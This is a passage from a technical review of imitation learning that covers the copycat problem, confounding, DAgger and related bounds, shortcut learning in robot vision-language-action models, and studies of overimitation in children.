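| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −52 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 701 | 2170 | 2428 |
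| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1080 | 1270 | 1336 |

The method never queried the expert, yet it roughly matched DAgger with the smaller number of queries and clearly beat it on Walker2d. It also scored higher than de Haan and colleagues' search among masks on all four tasks where Wen and colleagues could run that search. But it scored far below the expert on Humanoid and Reacher.

Giving the adversary the current action mattered most on Hopper, where the reward was 1,086 with it and 322 without it. On Walker2d it made no real difference.

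The Hopper results also show how misleading prediction error can be. The policy trained with the target-conditioned adversary but no bottleneck had about ten times the error of plain cloning from two observations when predicting the expert's next action (0.0095 against 0.0009), yet it earned more than twice the reward (683 against 293). To check that the excess information was gone from e, Wen and colleagues trained a new network to predict the previous action from e and the current action. It did no better than a network given only the current action.

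To use this method, an engineer must already know that the previous action is the incidental feature. Wen and colleagues report that the improvement was not yet significant on tasks with camera images, so the method did not solve the driving problem they began with.

### The objection that nothing is confounded

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that the copycat problem is not causal. A state and an action are confounded only if P(action | state) differs from P(action | do(state)). De Haan and colleagues name the previous state and action as the confounder, but the recordings contain both. If the learner's input includes everything the expert responds to, then the expert acts the same way in a state whether it was placed there or reached it on its own.

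Behavioral cloning will therefore find the expert's policy if it can represent that policy and has unlimited data covering every state. At the traffic light, a policy that reads the light perfectly gets 99 predictions right, one more than the copying policy. The learner can end up with the copying policy only if it has too few examples of the switch, or cannot represent or find the better policy.

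Spencer and colleagues attribute the damage to distribution shift caused by feedback. The learner relies on a feature that predicts the expert's action very well, and its own mistakes then change that feature. If the learner brakes once by mistake, that braking becomes an input that leads it to brake wrongly again.

The two accounts are closer than they sound. De Haan and colleagues also say that the harm appears only under distribution shift. The brake light alone is confounded with braking, because it predicts the driver's braking but does not cause it. Spencer and colleagues are right that the whole state, which includes the pedestrian, is not confounded with braking, but a learner can still pick the wrong part of that state, as de Haan and colleagues point out.

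If a policy repeats the expert's previous action because the data or the policy class is limited, an engineer can correct this without identifying what causes the expert's actions. Codevilla and colleagues show that more hours of the same kind of driving are not enough, but Spencer and colleagues have a much stronger requirement, that the data cover all the relevant states.

### How far one mistake can spread

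Behavioral cloning can make up to T²ε mistakes in T steps, where ε is the policy's error rate in the expert's states. This worst-case bound shows how much harm feedback can do. If the copying policy happens to get the first step right, it errs on one step in 100, so ε is 0.01 and T²ε is 100, which allows a mistake at every step. The policy actually makes 40 mistakes, one for each step it stands at the green light.

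DAgger's bound is uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over right afterward. If the penalty is the number of disagreements with the expert, u is 1 and the bound is 100 × 0.01, or one mistake.

DAgger gets this better bound by changing the data. The expert labels all 40 steps that the copying policy spends standing at the green light "accelerate". In the combined dataset, copying is wrong on 41 of 198 predictions instead of 1 of 99, so it no longer fits the data well.

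Spencer and colleagues add a bound for cases where the expert sometimes visits every state the learner reaches. Let C be the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. Cloning then makes at most TCuε mistakes, or T²ε if that is smaller. In the example, the expert spends one step stopped at a green light and the copying policy spends 40, so C is 40. The bound is 100 × 40 × 0.01 = 40, which equals the number of mistakes the policy makes.

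This leads them to distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Situation | What is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The learner can represent the expert's policy | Behavioral cloning with plenty of data |
| "Goldilocks" | It cannot, but the expert sometimes visits every state the learner reaches | The recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | It cannot, and the learner reaches states the expert never visits | Repeated questions to the expert |

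For the middle regime, they propose a family of methods called ALICE. The simplest one runs the learner in a simulator to see which states it reaches, then gives more weight to recordings of states the learner visits more often than the expert did. In the traffic light example, the single step where copying fails would count 40 times. If the estimated weights are accurate, the worst case again grows with T instead of T².

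Spencer and colleagues also tested plain cloning on standard benchmarks, with 25 demonstrations each, and it often came close to the expert. It scored 3,258 on Hopper, compared with the expert's 3,554, and 5,349 on Walker2d, compared with 5,496. They conclude that these benchmarks are too easy to show how errors compound, and the results left ALICE no room to improve on cloning. The results do not contradict the findings of Wen and colleagues, who made the same tasks harder by hiding the velocities. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that hiding part of the state can take a task out of the easy regime.

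### When the recording leaves something out

Spencer and colleagues concede an important exception when the expert responded to something the recording does not contain. That missing information is a real confounder, and cloning can fail even with unlimited data.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish two kinds of missing information. Their example is an airline's ticket prices. The staff who set the profit margin know about holidays and local events that the dataset omits. The final price also depends on operating costs, which the staff do not know when they set the margin and the dataset also omits. Shao and colleagues write the recorded action as

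action = expert's choice (given the state and the expert's private knowledge) + noise.

A longer history helps the imitator infer what the expert knew privately. Several weeks of high prices suggest a busy season, even if the data contain no calendar. But the history also reflects the noise. If operating costs have been high for days, recent prices reflect them, so a cloned policy learns their effect as if it were part of the expert's choice, and more data will not remove this bias.

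Shao and colleagues handle the noise by using older history as an instrumental variable, a standard tool in economics. They assume that the noise fades after k steps. Prices from more than k steps ago are then unrelated to today's costs but still help predict today's state. Their method learns to generate likely recent histories from the older history and trains the policy to predict the action from them. The generated histories don't reflect today's actual costs, so the policy can't learn from those costs.

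They tested the method on a simulated ticket market and on three robot tasks with a hidden target speed and added noise. In the ticket market, plain cloning did about as badly as a random policy, with or without history. An earlier instrumental method, which handled the noise but could not infer the season, did better than cloning. The new method did best, though its lead shrank as k grew. At k = 20 in the ticket market, the lead had almost disappeared, because prices from 20 steps ago are little help in inferring the current season.

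The right remedy depends on what the recording lacks. Varied data, a more flexible policy, reweighting or DAgger can help if the recording contains everything the expert used. If it lacks something the expert knew, the learner needs history or access to the expert. If unknown noise affected both states and actions, the learner needs an instrumental-variable method or something similar. Shao and colleagues agree with Spencer and colleagues that the confounder in the brake-light and copycat studies is, at least implicitly, in the observations.

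Sometimes no method can recover the missing information from demonstrations. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that know the context when they act but have expert recordings that omit it. Suppose a robot learns to help patients dress, each of whom has one weak arm, and the recordings show the caregiver starting with the left arm 70% of the time. If the left arm was the weak one in 70% of those patients, the rule was "weak arm first". If it was the weak one in 30%, the rule was "weak arm last". The recordings fit both rules, and a robot that chooses the wrong one will dress every patient in the wrong order. Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that such cases exist when the frequency of each context in the recordings is unknown and the context affects what counts as success but not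 how the world responds to actions.

### A drone that copied its last command

*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) tested several of these remedies on one policy, trained on about 5.5 million frames from an expert planner to fly a drone through simulated forests. The policy's median error on held-out frames was 0.02 meters per second, but it failed all 60 missions in flight.

To find the reason, Lee replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame. Replacing the last command changed the policy's output by 0.85 meters per second, while replacing the image or the goal changed it by only 0.01. When Lee withheld the last command, the policy relied instead on another incidental input, the measured velocity, which is nearly the same information.

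DAgger produced the first successes, with 21.1% of 180 missions completed. A second round of DAgger lowered the success rate to 12.8%, and none of four further training variants exceeded 15.6%. One of these variants gave extra weight to moments when the action changes, an idea from later work by Wen and colleagues. The policies still copied the previous command on the expert's frames.

The labels may explain part of this plateau. The planner that produced them had access to the layout of the whole forest, but the drone's camera covered only 73 degrees, so the labels sometimes depended on trees outside the camera's view. Lee also trained each variant only once. The largest improvement came from a separate safety program that keeps a record of obstacles and overrides dangerous commands. It raised success for the first DAgger policy to 52.2% but did not stop the copying itself.

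### Choosing key frames from a robot's history

Much of the 2026 work on robots tries to keep the useful part of the history by selecting a few frames. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, argue that the main difficulty is the number of possible histories. If each of 20 past moments could have gone two ways, there are over a million possible histories, and demonstrations cover only a tiny fraction of them. For example, a robot that misses a spoon three times has a history unlike any in its training data.

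They found that better training objectives could not make up for this. One simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit code, so it had to track how many buttons it had pressed. They also trained its network to predict that number. The predictions became more accurate on new expert runs, but on the robot's own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from about 56% to 19%.

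Policies trained to predict the next 50 actions kept track of their progress better on their own runs than policies trained to predict 10. This is probably because the last action predicts the next one well but predicts an action 50 steps later poorly.

The method, Big Picture Policies (BPP), replaces the full history with key frames, which show events that matter for the task. An engineer describes each event in words, such as "a drawer is open and its inside is visible", and a vision-language model checks the camera image for the event once a second. The policy receives the current image and the first frame of each event. Key frames are sparse and usually several seconds old, so they reveal little about the last action. As a result, one of Wen and colleagues' two conditions for copying no longer holds.

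Sobol Mark and colleagues tested BPP on a real two-armed robot and compared it with three other kinds of policy. The first used only the current image, and the second used evenly spaced past images. The third also used evenly spaced past images but was additionally trained to predict past actions.

| Task | Current image | Past images | Past images, predicting past actions | BPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
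| Find a key in drawers | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Serve two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Replace a mug | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Mean of the four tasks | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

With ordinary past images as input, the marshmallow robot sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. On the mug task, adding demonstrations at first made this kind of policy worse, but with enough of them it performed as well as BPP. This fits Spencer and colleagues' view that limited data causes the problem. That view doesn't apply to every kind of copying, because in Guo and colleagues' correction module, copying the large model's action remains an exact solution however much data is added.

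*KEMO* (2026) chooses frames differently, keeping those in which the robot's actions have changed the state of the task. On a task of covering blocks, this succeeded in 3 of 12 trials, compared with 1 of 12 for keeping the most recent frames and 0 of 12 for evenly spaced ones. Twelve trials are too few to establish the size of the advantage. One weakness of evenly spaced frames is that each retry lengthens the run and changes which moments they show. *KeyMemVLA* (2026) describes two more approaches: EventVLA predicts when to store a frame, and Keyframe-Chaining VLA retrieves frames according to how far the task has progressed.

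The selection can be slow or wrong. *Workspace Models* (2026) objects that consulting a large vision-language model during a task causes significant delays. In BPP, each answer takes three to five seconds, and on the mug task some answers came too late for the robot's next decision. The model also sometimes mistook an empty-handed drop for a successful scoop, and the marshmallow robot then pressed the "finished" button too early. Even when every answer is correct, the policy remembers only the kinds of events that the engineer described.

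## Robots that act on the background or the camera angle

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Engineers usually start with a model already trained on web images and text, then train it further on robot demonstrations of many tasks. The resulting model has been trained on far more data than the walkers and drones that copied their last action, but it still learns incidental features.

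Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot recordings. When instructed in a simulator to "put the spoon on the towel", all three models consistently went for a Coke can instead. The training data included both tasks, but in separately recorded parts.

They then produced the same kind of error on a real robot arm with π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. They fine-tuned it on two instructions, one always paired with camera angle A and the other always with angle B. When the robot received the second instruction with the camera at angle A, it carried out the first. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

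### Why the camera angle can replace the instruction

A policy that avoids the shortcut meets the condition from Tong and colleagues, P(a|u,v) = P(a|u), where u is here the instruction and the positions of the objects, and v is the camera angle and the background. The task that the fine-tuned π0 performed instead depended mainly on v. Behavioral cloning did not penalize this, because the camera angle predicted the demonstrated task as well as the instruction did.

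Xing and colleagues worked out how strong this link is when a dataset consists of two equally large parts with no tasks or camera angles in common. Within each part, tasks and angles vary independently. The strength of the link, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for fully determined, is

2 I(u,v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4).

I(u,v) is the number of bits that v reveals about u, and H is entropy, which measures variety in bits. C is the sum of the entropies of tasks and of camera angles within both parts.

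When each part has one task and one angle, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the angle fully identifies the task. When each part has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, C is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. The angle still identifies the part a scene belongs to, but the policy has to read the instruction to choose among that part's four tasks. If both parts contained the same tasks and angles in the same proportions, the link would be 0.

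Open X-Embodiment is close to the bad case. Xing and colleagues compared 27 of its sub-datasets with ordinary image collections and found much less visual variety within each sub-dataset and very little overlap between sub-datasets. A laboratory can't easily change its room, robot and camera between recordings. The instructions also differ between sub-datasets, but less than the images do, since many involve picking up or opening something. Xing and colleagues suspect that networks learn the larger visual differences first.

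They checked the theory on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. All three models they tried relied less on the shortcut when the camera angles within each part were more varied or the two parts were more alike. But when they raised the number of angles from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own angle, one model's success with swapped angles dropped to zero, because each angle now identified a single task.

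Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both angles, raised the real robot's success with swapped angles from 20% to 75%, even though the original two objects still appeared from only one angle each. The robot also stopped attempting the wrong task. Generating artificial views of the original scenes from the other angle raised success only to 55%.

### Measuring the pull of the cue inside a model

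Whether a robot uses the camera angle to choose its task depends on the model as well as the training data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several models on the same two LIBERO tasks, each with its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. The standard version of SmolVLA, a small model, never attempted the wrong task, but versions built on other vision-language models often did. Even the standard version completed only 10% of the swapped tasks when the two angles were furthest apart.

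To predict which models would follow the camera angle, they devised a measure called the action margin. It uses h, the model's internal state just before it produces an action. First they average h over the training scenes for each task. Then they show the model a swapped scene and calculate

m = (distance from h to c_task − distance from h to c_cue) / distance from c_task to c_cue.

Here c_task is the average state for the task in the instruction, and c_cue is the average state for the task previously paired with the camera angle. If h is 8 units from c_task and 4 from c_cue, and the two averages are 10 units apart, m is 0.4. A positive m means that h is closer to the average for the wrong task.

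Across 21 combinations of model and camera angles, ranking the models by action margin gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their rate of wrong-task attempts (a rank correlation of 0.83). Computing the margin requires only the first image of each recording and no robot runs, but someone has to know which cue to swap.

Gerigk and colleagues also blocked information from the image or the instruction in one network layer at a time. In the early layers, the image shifted the internal state toward the wrong task. In SmolVLA, the instruction shifted it back toward the correct task in later layers. In the models that followed the camera angle, the instruction's effect was weak or in the wrong direction.

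### Pulling a book from a shelf

An incidental feature can mislead a robot even if the demonstrations contain some counterexamples. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, trained a robot arm to take a particular book from a shelf. If the book stands alone, the robot can pull it out horizontally. If another book lies on top, the robot has to pull the target out vertically so that the other book doesn't fall. The 120 demonstrations showed each motion equally often, but not against the same background:

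| Background | Target book | Motion | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Alone | Horizontal | 60 |
| White | Under another book | Vertical | 20 |
| Dark | Under another book | Vertical | 40 |

A horizontal pull appeared in three-quarters of the demonstrations with a white background and in none of those with a dark one. The intended feature is the book on top, and the background is incidental.

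In the tests, the background was always white, and the number and positions of the other books on the shelves varied slightly. The policy succeeded in 11 of 25 runs (44%). It often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, which then fell.

An engineer who looked only at the failed runs could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Demo-SCORE, an earlier method, trains a classifier to distinguish states in successful runs from states in failed runs, then keeps the demonstrations that resemble the successful ones. Here the robot tended to succeed when the book stood alone and fail when it was stacked, so the classifier associated stacked books with failure. Acting on that result would mean discarding demonstrations with a stacked book. Without the 20 of these that have a white background, every remaining white-background demonstration would show a horizontal pull, and the shortcut would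 fit the data perfectly.

### How CUPID estimates a demonstration's effect

CUPID estimates how the robot's success would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. Retraining the policy once for every demonstration would take too long, so the method works from a single trained policy:

1. The robot performs the task 25 times. Each run gets a result R of +1 for success or −1 for failure.
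2. The program takes each action a′ that the robot chose in some state s′, and each state-action pair (s, a) in the demonstration. It estimates how giving (s, a) more weight would change the log-probability of a′.
3. For each run, it adds up these estimates, divides by the length of the run and multiplies by R.
4. The average over all runs is the demonstration's score.

The estimate in step 2 is called an influence function:

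Ψ = −∇log π(a′|s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

The last term, ∇ℓ(s, a), is the gradient of the training error on the demonstrated pair. The matrix H (not entropy here) describes the curvature of the error over the whole dataset. Its inverse turns the gradient into the shift in the policy's parameters that the extra weight would cause. The first term gives the effect of that shift on the probability of a′.

Suppose there were just three runs, with these invented totals before the multiplication by R:

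| Demonstration (white background) | Success, book alone | Failure, book stacked | Failure, book stacked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal pull | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.23 |
| Vertical pull | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.37 |

The horizontal demonstration made the robot's actions more likely in all three runs. One of those runs succeeded and two failed, so the demonstration's score is (0.3 − 0.5 − 0.5)/3, or −0.23. The vertical demonstration made the actions in the failed runs less likely, so its score is positive. The engineer only has to say whether each run succeeded and doesn't have to specify anything about the background.

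Agia and colleagues used CUPID's scores to remove half of the training data, mostly horizontal pulls against a white background. The remaining data was more balanced, and a policy trained on it succeeded in 84% of runs. Two methods that favor smooth, consistent demonstrations brought almost no improvement because they tended to keep the horizontal pulls.

In practice, the calculation is approximate. The robot used a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise and has no simple formula for log π. Agia and colleagues first substituted the training error, but the demonstrations it picked out rarely resembled the robot's actions. The size of the network's noise prediction worked better. The scores are noisy when there are few runs, but a rough ranking is enough to decide what to remove. The scores also ignore interactions between demonstrations, and the engineer has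 to decide how many to discard.

CUPID also depends on the 20 demonstrations of a vertical pull against a white background, because selecting recordings cannot separate two features that occur together in all of them.

### Scrubbing, perturbing and mixing

Other methods change what the model learns from its recordings, or add new material to them. Gerigk and colleagues make the task hard to read from the image, which they call task scrubbing. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, use perturbative training, which adds decoys and other changes to the data so that the usual cues no longer suffice. Tong and colleagues mix real recordings with artificial versions that have new backgrounds. The methods faced different tests, so the figures below do not rank them:

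| Method | Test | Success before | Success after | What the engineer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID | White background, diffusion policy | 44% | 84% | The result of each run |
| Task scrubbing | Swapped camera angles, π0 | 0% | 48% | A task label for each recording, and swapped scenes for tuning |
| Perturbative training | New layouts with distractors, π0.5 | 42% | 84% | The cues to guard against, and edits that keep the recorded action correct |
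| Data composition | New background, π0 | 5% | 85% | The kinds of visual change to generate |

None of them asks a person directly which visual feature matters.

Task scrubbing resembles the adversary that Wen and colleagues used against copied actions, but its small classifier learns to identify the task from the visual features, while the visual part of the model learns to make the classifier fail. This training keeps changing the visual features, which makes them an unreliable sign of the task, so the model learns to use the instruction, which stays the same.

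Scrubbing eliminated π0's wrong-task attempts, which had occurred in 99% of swapped trials, and hardly changed its success on the original combinations. It worked less well on π0.5, the successor to π0. In one of three training runs, the model still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time, and average success on the original combinations fell from 66% to 45%. Gerigk and colleagues also tried simply penalizing the model for attending to the image, but π0 still attempted the wrong task in 68% of swapped trials.

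After scrubbing, a newly trained classifier could still identify the task from the visual features, so a cue can remain in a model without controlling its actions. In principle, scrubbing doesn't require the engineer to know what the cue is, but Gerigk and colleagues chose how strongly to scrub by checking performance on swapped scenes, which requires knowing what to swap. They have no reliable way to choose this without such scenes, and they tested only pairs of tasks.

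Liu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 to put a named object into a named container and identified three ways the robot followed the wrong cue. It might reach for whatever was near its wrist camera, repeat its usual action with an object even if the instruction used a different verb, or lift its gripper after closing it on nothing. Doubling the number of demonstrations to 1,000 by adding more of the same kind raised success only from 42% to 48%.

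Their training data therefore include three changes:

- An image editor adds distracting objects to the wrist camera's view, away from the path of the grasp.
- Detailed captions state which object the robot handles, where it is and what the robot does with it.
- Extra segments show random movements and failed attempts, with labels for what the robot actually did.

Together, these reduced reaches for a distractor from 68% to 20% of trials, and lifts after an empty grasp from 82% to 24%. When the decoys could appear anywhere, including in the path of the grasp, success fell to 40%, slightly below the ordinary policy, because the recorded movement was no longer right for the edited scene. Relabeling also can't teach the robot a behavior, such as reopening its gripper after an empty grasp, unless some recording shows it.

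Tong and colleagues vary their training data with a video generator that changes the background or lighting in a recording but keeps the outlines and movements. Too much artificial video can make the trained policies less accurate. The researchers scored policies on how accurately they predicted actions in familiar and altered scenes. The score was 56 with equal amounts of real and artificial video, 60 with twice as much artificial as real video, and 37 with three times as much.

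They choose the ratio from the data alone to avoid training a policy for every mixture. They pass the images through a pretrained network, find the direction in which its features vary most, and divide the size of the average along that direction by the spread. This value was highest for equal amounts, which was close to the best mixture, and lowest at three to one. It is a rough guide, since it was higher at five to one than at four to one while the policy's score was lower. The real-robot tests compared the chosen mixture only with real data, so they don't show how much the choice of ratio contributed to the gain.

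### Ignoring too much

A policy that ignores everything also satisfies P(a|u,v) = P(a|u), so the condition rules out the shortcut but doesn't ensure that the policy uses the intended features. For example, when Liu and colleagues removed the wrist camera, the robot reached for distractors in only 12% of trials, but its overall success fell to 26%. It also picked the right object only 48% of the time, compared with 90% after perturbative training.

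In a subtler case, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026, *What Matters, When?*) trained a simulated arm to put an object into a container, with both in random positions. It succeeded 99.7% of the time in clean scenes but only 14.0% when similar objects and containers were present. Much of the drop came from choosing the wrong item. With three other objects of the same color in view, the robot picked up the right one in only 39.2% of runs, but when it did, it nearly always finished the task.

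Pasting distractors into the training images raised success to 64.0%. A second version, which also learned where to look at each stage and received small pictures of the target object and container, reached 88.5%. The first version's internal state changed less when distractors appeared, but it also contained less information about the container's position. The first version placed only 66.3% of the objects it had lifted, compared with 100% for the second. Chavan and colleagues conclude that a robust policy has to preserve the relevant geometry as well as suppress the effect of distractors.

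### Robustness in late 2026

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) introduced a widely used test that changes LIBERO scenes in seven ways, including the camera angle, the background, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Scores have risen quickly since then, but unevenly:

| Model | Original scenes | New camera angle | New background | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.8% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
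| X-VLA | 98.1% | 23.4% | 96.0% | 71.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 75.4% | 94.6% | 85.7% |

The last two rows come from *ΔWAM* (2026), whose own model scored 87.8% overall, the best result in that comparison. The model learns to predict future video as well as actions, and training gives extra weight to the parts of the future that the robot's actions can change, so backgrounds and untouched objects get less weight. A similar model without this weighting scored 51.5%.

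Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, also train a model to predict the future, but in a form that stays the same when the camera angle, background or image quality changes. With swapped camera angles, success rose from 0% to 58%. On four kinds of visual change in LIBERO-Plus, the model averaged 69.1%, with a range of only 68.4% to 70.0%. The engineer has to choose in advance which visual changes the prediction should ignore.

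Harder tests still produce large drops in success rates. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance, such as blurred images, delayed commands and misleading extra text in the instruction. Success rates fell from 79–97% in undisturbed runs to 40–63%. On average, adding an irrelevant object reduced success the least, and covering part of the camera's view reduced it the most. Not all of these failures come from shortcuts, because a covered camera may hide something the robot needs.

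A model that scores well on such a test can still learn a new shortcut. π0.5 does well on LIBERO-Plus, where the changed camera angles are unfamiliar but aren't associated with another task. After Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned it on two tasks, each shown from a different camera angle, it attempted the wrong task in every trial where the angles were swapped.

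## Children who copy needless steps on a puzzle box

Nothing in the recordings that misled π0.5 showed whether the camera angle mattered. By contrast, a child who watches an adult open a transparent box can see that some of the steps do nothing. Many children copy those steps anyway, which psychologists call overimitation. *‘Over-imitation’*, a 2019 review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, defines it as copying actions that the observer can see are unnecessary for the goal. Copying every step on an opaque box does not count, because the observer cannot tell which steps work.

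### A useful hole and a useless one

The research began with a comparison of chimpanzees and children. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, built two boxes that differed only in that one was opaque and the other clear. Each had a hole in the top, behind a bolt, and a hole in the front, behind a small door. The front hole led to a tube with a reward at the bottom. A stick pushed into the top hole just hit a barrier. A human demonstrator opened the box as follows:

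1. She hit the bolt three times with the stick, then pushed or dragged it out.
2. She put the stick into the top hole, where it struck the barrier.
3. She lifted the door or slid it aside.
4. She put the stick into the front hole and pulled out the reward.

Only the last two steps were necessary. The tube was black in both boxes and the food had a black wrapper, so nobody could simply aim for the food, even with the clear box. But the clear box did show the stick hitting the barrier.

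Horner and Whiten tested 12 chimpanzees, aged two to six, at a sanctuary in Uganda. Each saw three demonstrations before its first attempt and one more before each of the next two. Half of them started with the opaque box and half with the clear one, then switched after a break of 20 to 30 minutes. The 16 children, aged three and four, came from nurseries in Scotland and followed the same schedule, with a sticker as the reward. For each learner, Horner and Whiten calculated

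insertions into the top hole / (insertions into the top hole + insertions into the front hole).

The median results were:

| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59.05% | 6.25% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8.34% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 70.84% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees that started with the opaque box used the top hole often, then largely stopped when they could see inside. Those that started with the clear box kept ignoring the top hole after the box became opaque, apparently applying what they had learned. The children's behavior did not differ significantly between the clear and opaque boxes.

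Two further tests suggested that the chimpanzees understood what they saw in the clear box. Given a choice between a rake that would touch a piece of food when pulled and one that would miss it, they chose correctly in a median of 80% of trials. When a transparent barrier blocked one of two pieces of food, they chose correctly in 75%. Chance was 50% in both tests.

The children were probably not copying to please someone who was watching. In a pilot study, children had told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her. In the main study, she therefore told the children they could do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, and that she would be outside and unable to see them. They still used the top hole, and many put the bolt and door back in place before calling her in.

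### Did the chimpanzees copy actions or places?

The measure records where the stick went but not how the learner moved it, so a chimpanzee that had learned only that the stick could go in the top hole would get the same score as one that had copied the demonstrator's movements. Tennie (2010) points out that most studies of this kind do not separate the types of information that chimpanzees could have taken from a demonstration. In some, the chimpanzees may have learned only where to apply an action, not the action itself. Tennie lists Horner and Whiten's study as a possible exception.

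The way the chimpanzees opened the door is some evidence of more detailed copying. Those that had seen the demonstrator lift it did so in a median of 96% of openings, compared with 33% for those that had seen her slide it. But they could also have learned this from the door's movement, without attending to her hand. The bolt provides no such evidence, because most of the chimpanzees left it in place after finding that the stick fitted through a gap behind it. The children almost always copied the demonstrated method for both the bolt and the door.

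This objection applies more to what the chimpanzees copied from the opaque box than to the difference between the species. The chimpanzees largely stopped using the useless hole when they could see that it was useless, and the children did not. The result needed repeating because it came from groups of only six chimpanzees and eight children. Hoehl and colleagues report that a smaller number of later ape studies agree with it, and Science News' *When kids imitate others, they're just being human* describes one in which children copied far more than bonobos. According to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, there is still no evidence that apes copy actions they can see are irrelevant.

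### Teaching children to name the silly steps

If children copy needless steps because they assume they are supposed to, an adult should be able to correct that assumption. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tested this with children aged three to five. The experimenter first took toy dinosaurs out of eight familiar transparent containers. With a plastic jar, for example, he tapped the side with a feather and then unscrewed the lid. After each container, he asked the child which actions he "had to do" and which were "silly".

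The experimenter praised right answers warmly. When a child got the jar wrong, he corrected her and took the dinosaur out again without the feather. He gave no feedback on the last two containers, which served as a test. Among children aged four and over, 76% answered correctly about both, compared with 41% of the younger ones.

Each of the 63 children then watched the experimenter take a toy turtle out of two of three unfamiliar, largely transparent objects, called the Puzzle Box, the Cage and the Dome. He again included a needless step, such as removing a bolt from the Puzzle Box or turning the basket inside the Cage. He told the child that she could get the turtle out however she wanted, then left the room. A control group of 62 children had the same training but had to open the objects without seeing a demonstration. Few of them used the unnecessary mechanisms, so the objects were not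 too hard to understand.

Lyons and colleagues then tried two ways to make copying less likely. In one, the experimenter announced that the study was over and gave the child a prize. He then pretended to worry that his assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back, and asked the child to check while he hurried to prepare for the next participant. In the other, he warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra, just like the feather", and told them to do only what they had to.

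| Situation | How often children copied the needless step |
|---|---|
| Left alone after training | Far more often than the control group used the same mechanism (odds ratios: Puzzle Box 147.0, Cage 21.9, Dome 5.1) |
| Asked to check for the turtle | No significant fall for the Cage or Dome; a clear fall for the Puzzle Box, but still four times the control group's rate |
| Warned to leave out silly steps | No significant difference from children who had no warning |

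An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. Suppose that, of 38 children who had watched the experimenter, 36 removed the bolt. Their odds of removing it would be 18 to 1. If 6 of 55 children in the control group removed it, their odds would be about 1 to 8, and the odds ratio would be 147.

The children who had done best in training copied needless steps as often as the rest. They could tell that tapping a jar with a feather was pointless, but they did not apply this to an equally transparent object they had never seen before. The study's most important result for how to correct an imitator is that the correction worked for the demonstrations it covered but did not transfer to the next one.

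The experiment on the warning had only about 15 children per object, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Another study found the opposite of the turtle-checking result. According to Hoehl and colleagues, McGuigan and Robertson (2015) told children of similar age that the experiment was over, and most of them then switched to the efficient method.

### When the copying stopped

Lyons and colleagues argue that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on an unfamiliar object as causes of the result. If so, children should stop copying an action when it could not be a cause. To test this, they built a fourth object, the Igloo, which had two halves and a removable connector. The experimenter performed a needless action on one half and took the turtle out of the other.

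The connector joined the halves for some children, but for others there was a gap between them, so the needless action would have had to act at a distance, which even young infants find surprising. The experimenter did the same things in both cases, but the children copied the needless action much more often when the halves were joined (odds ratio 5.3). When there was a gap, they performed it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. The result comes from only 29 children and just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04).

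Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues extended this work in a 2011 paper, *The scope and limits of overimitation in the transmission of artefact culture*. Hoehl and colleagues summarize two of its findings. Children did not copy needless actions that the adult seemed to perform by accident. They did copy deliberate ones, even when this slowed them down and they repeatedly lost a race against an orangutan puppet for a reward.

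Showing children the efficient method can also stop them from copying needless steps, but the effect depends on when they see it and who shows them. Schleihauf and colleagues showed five-year-olds the efficient method first, and none of them added a needless step. When another adult then demonstrated needless steps, some children adopted a few, but no more often than children who had seen no demonstration.

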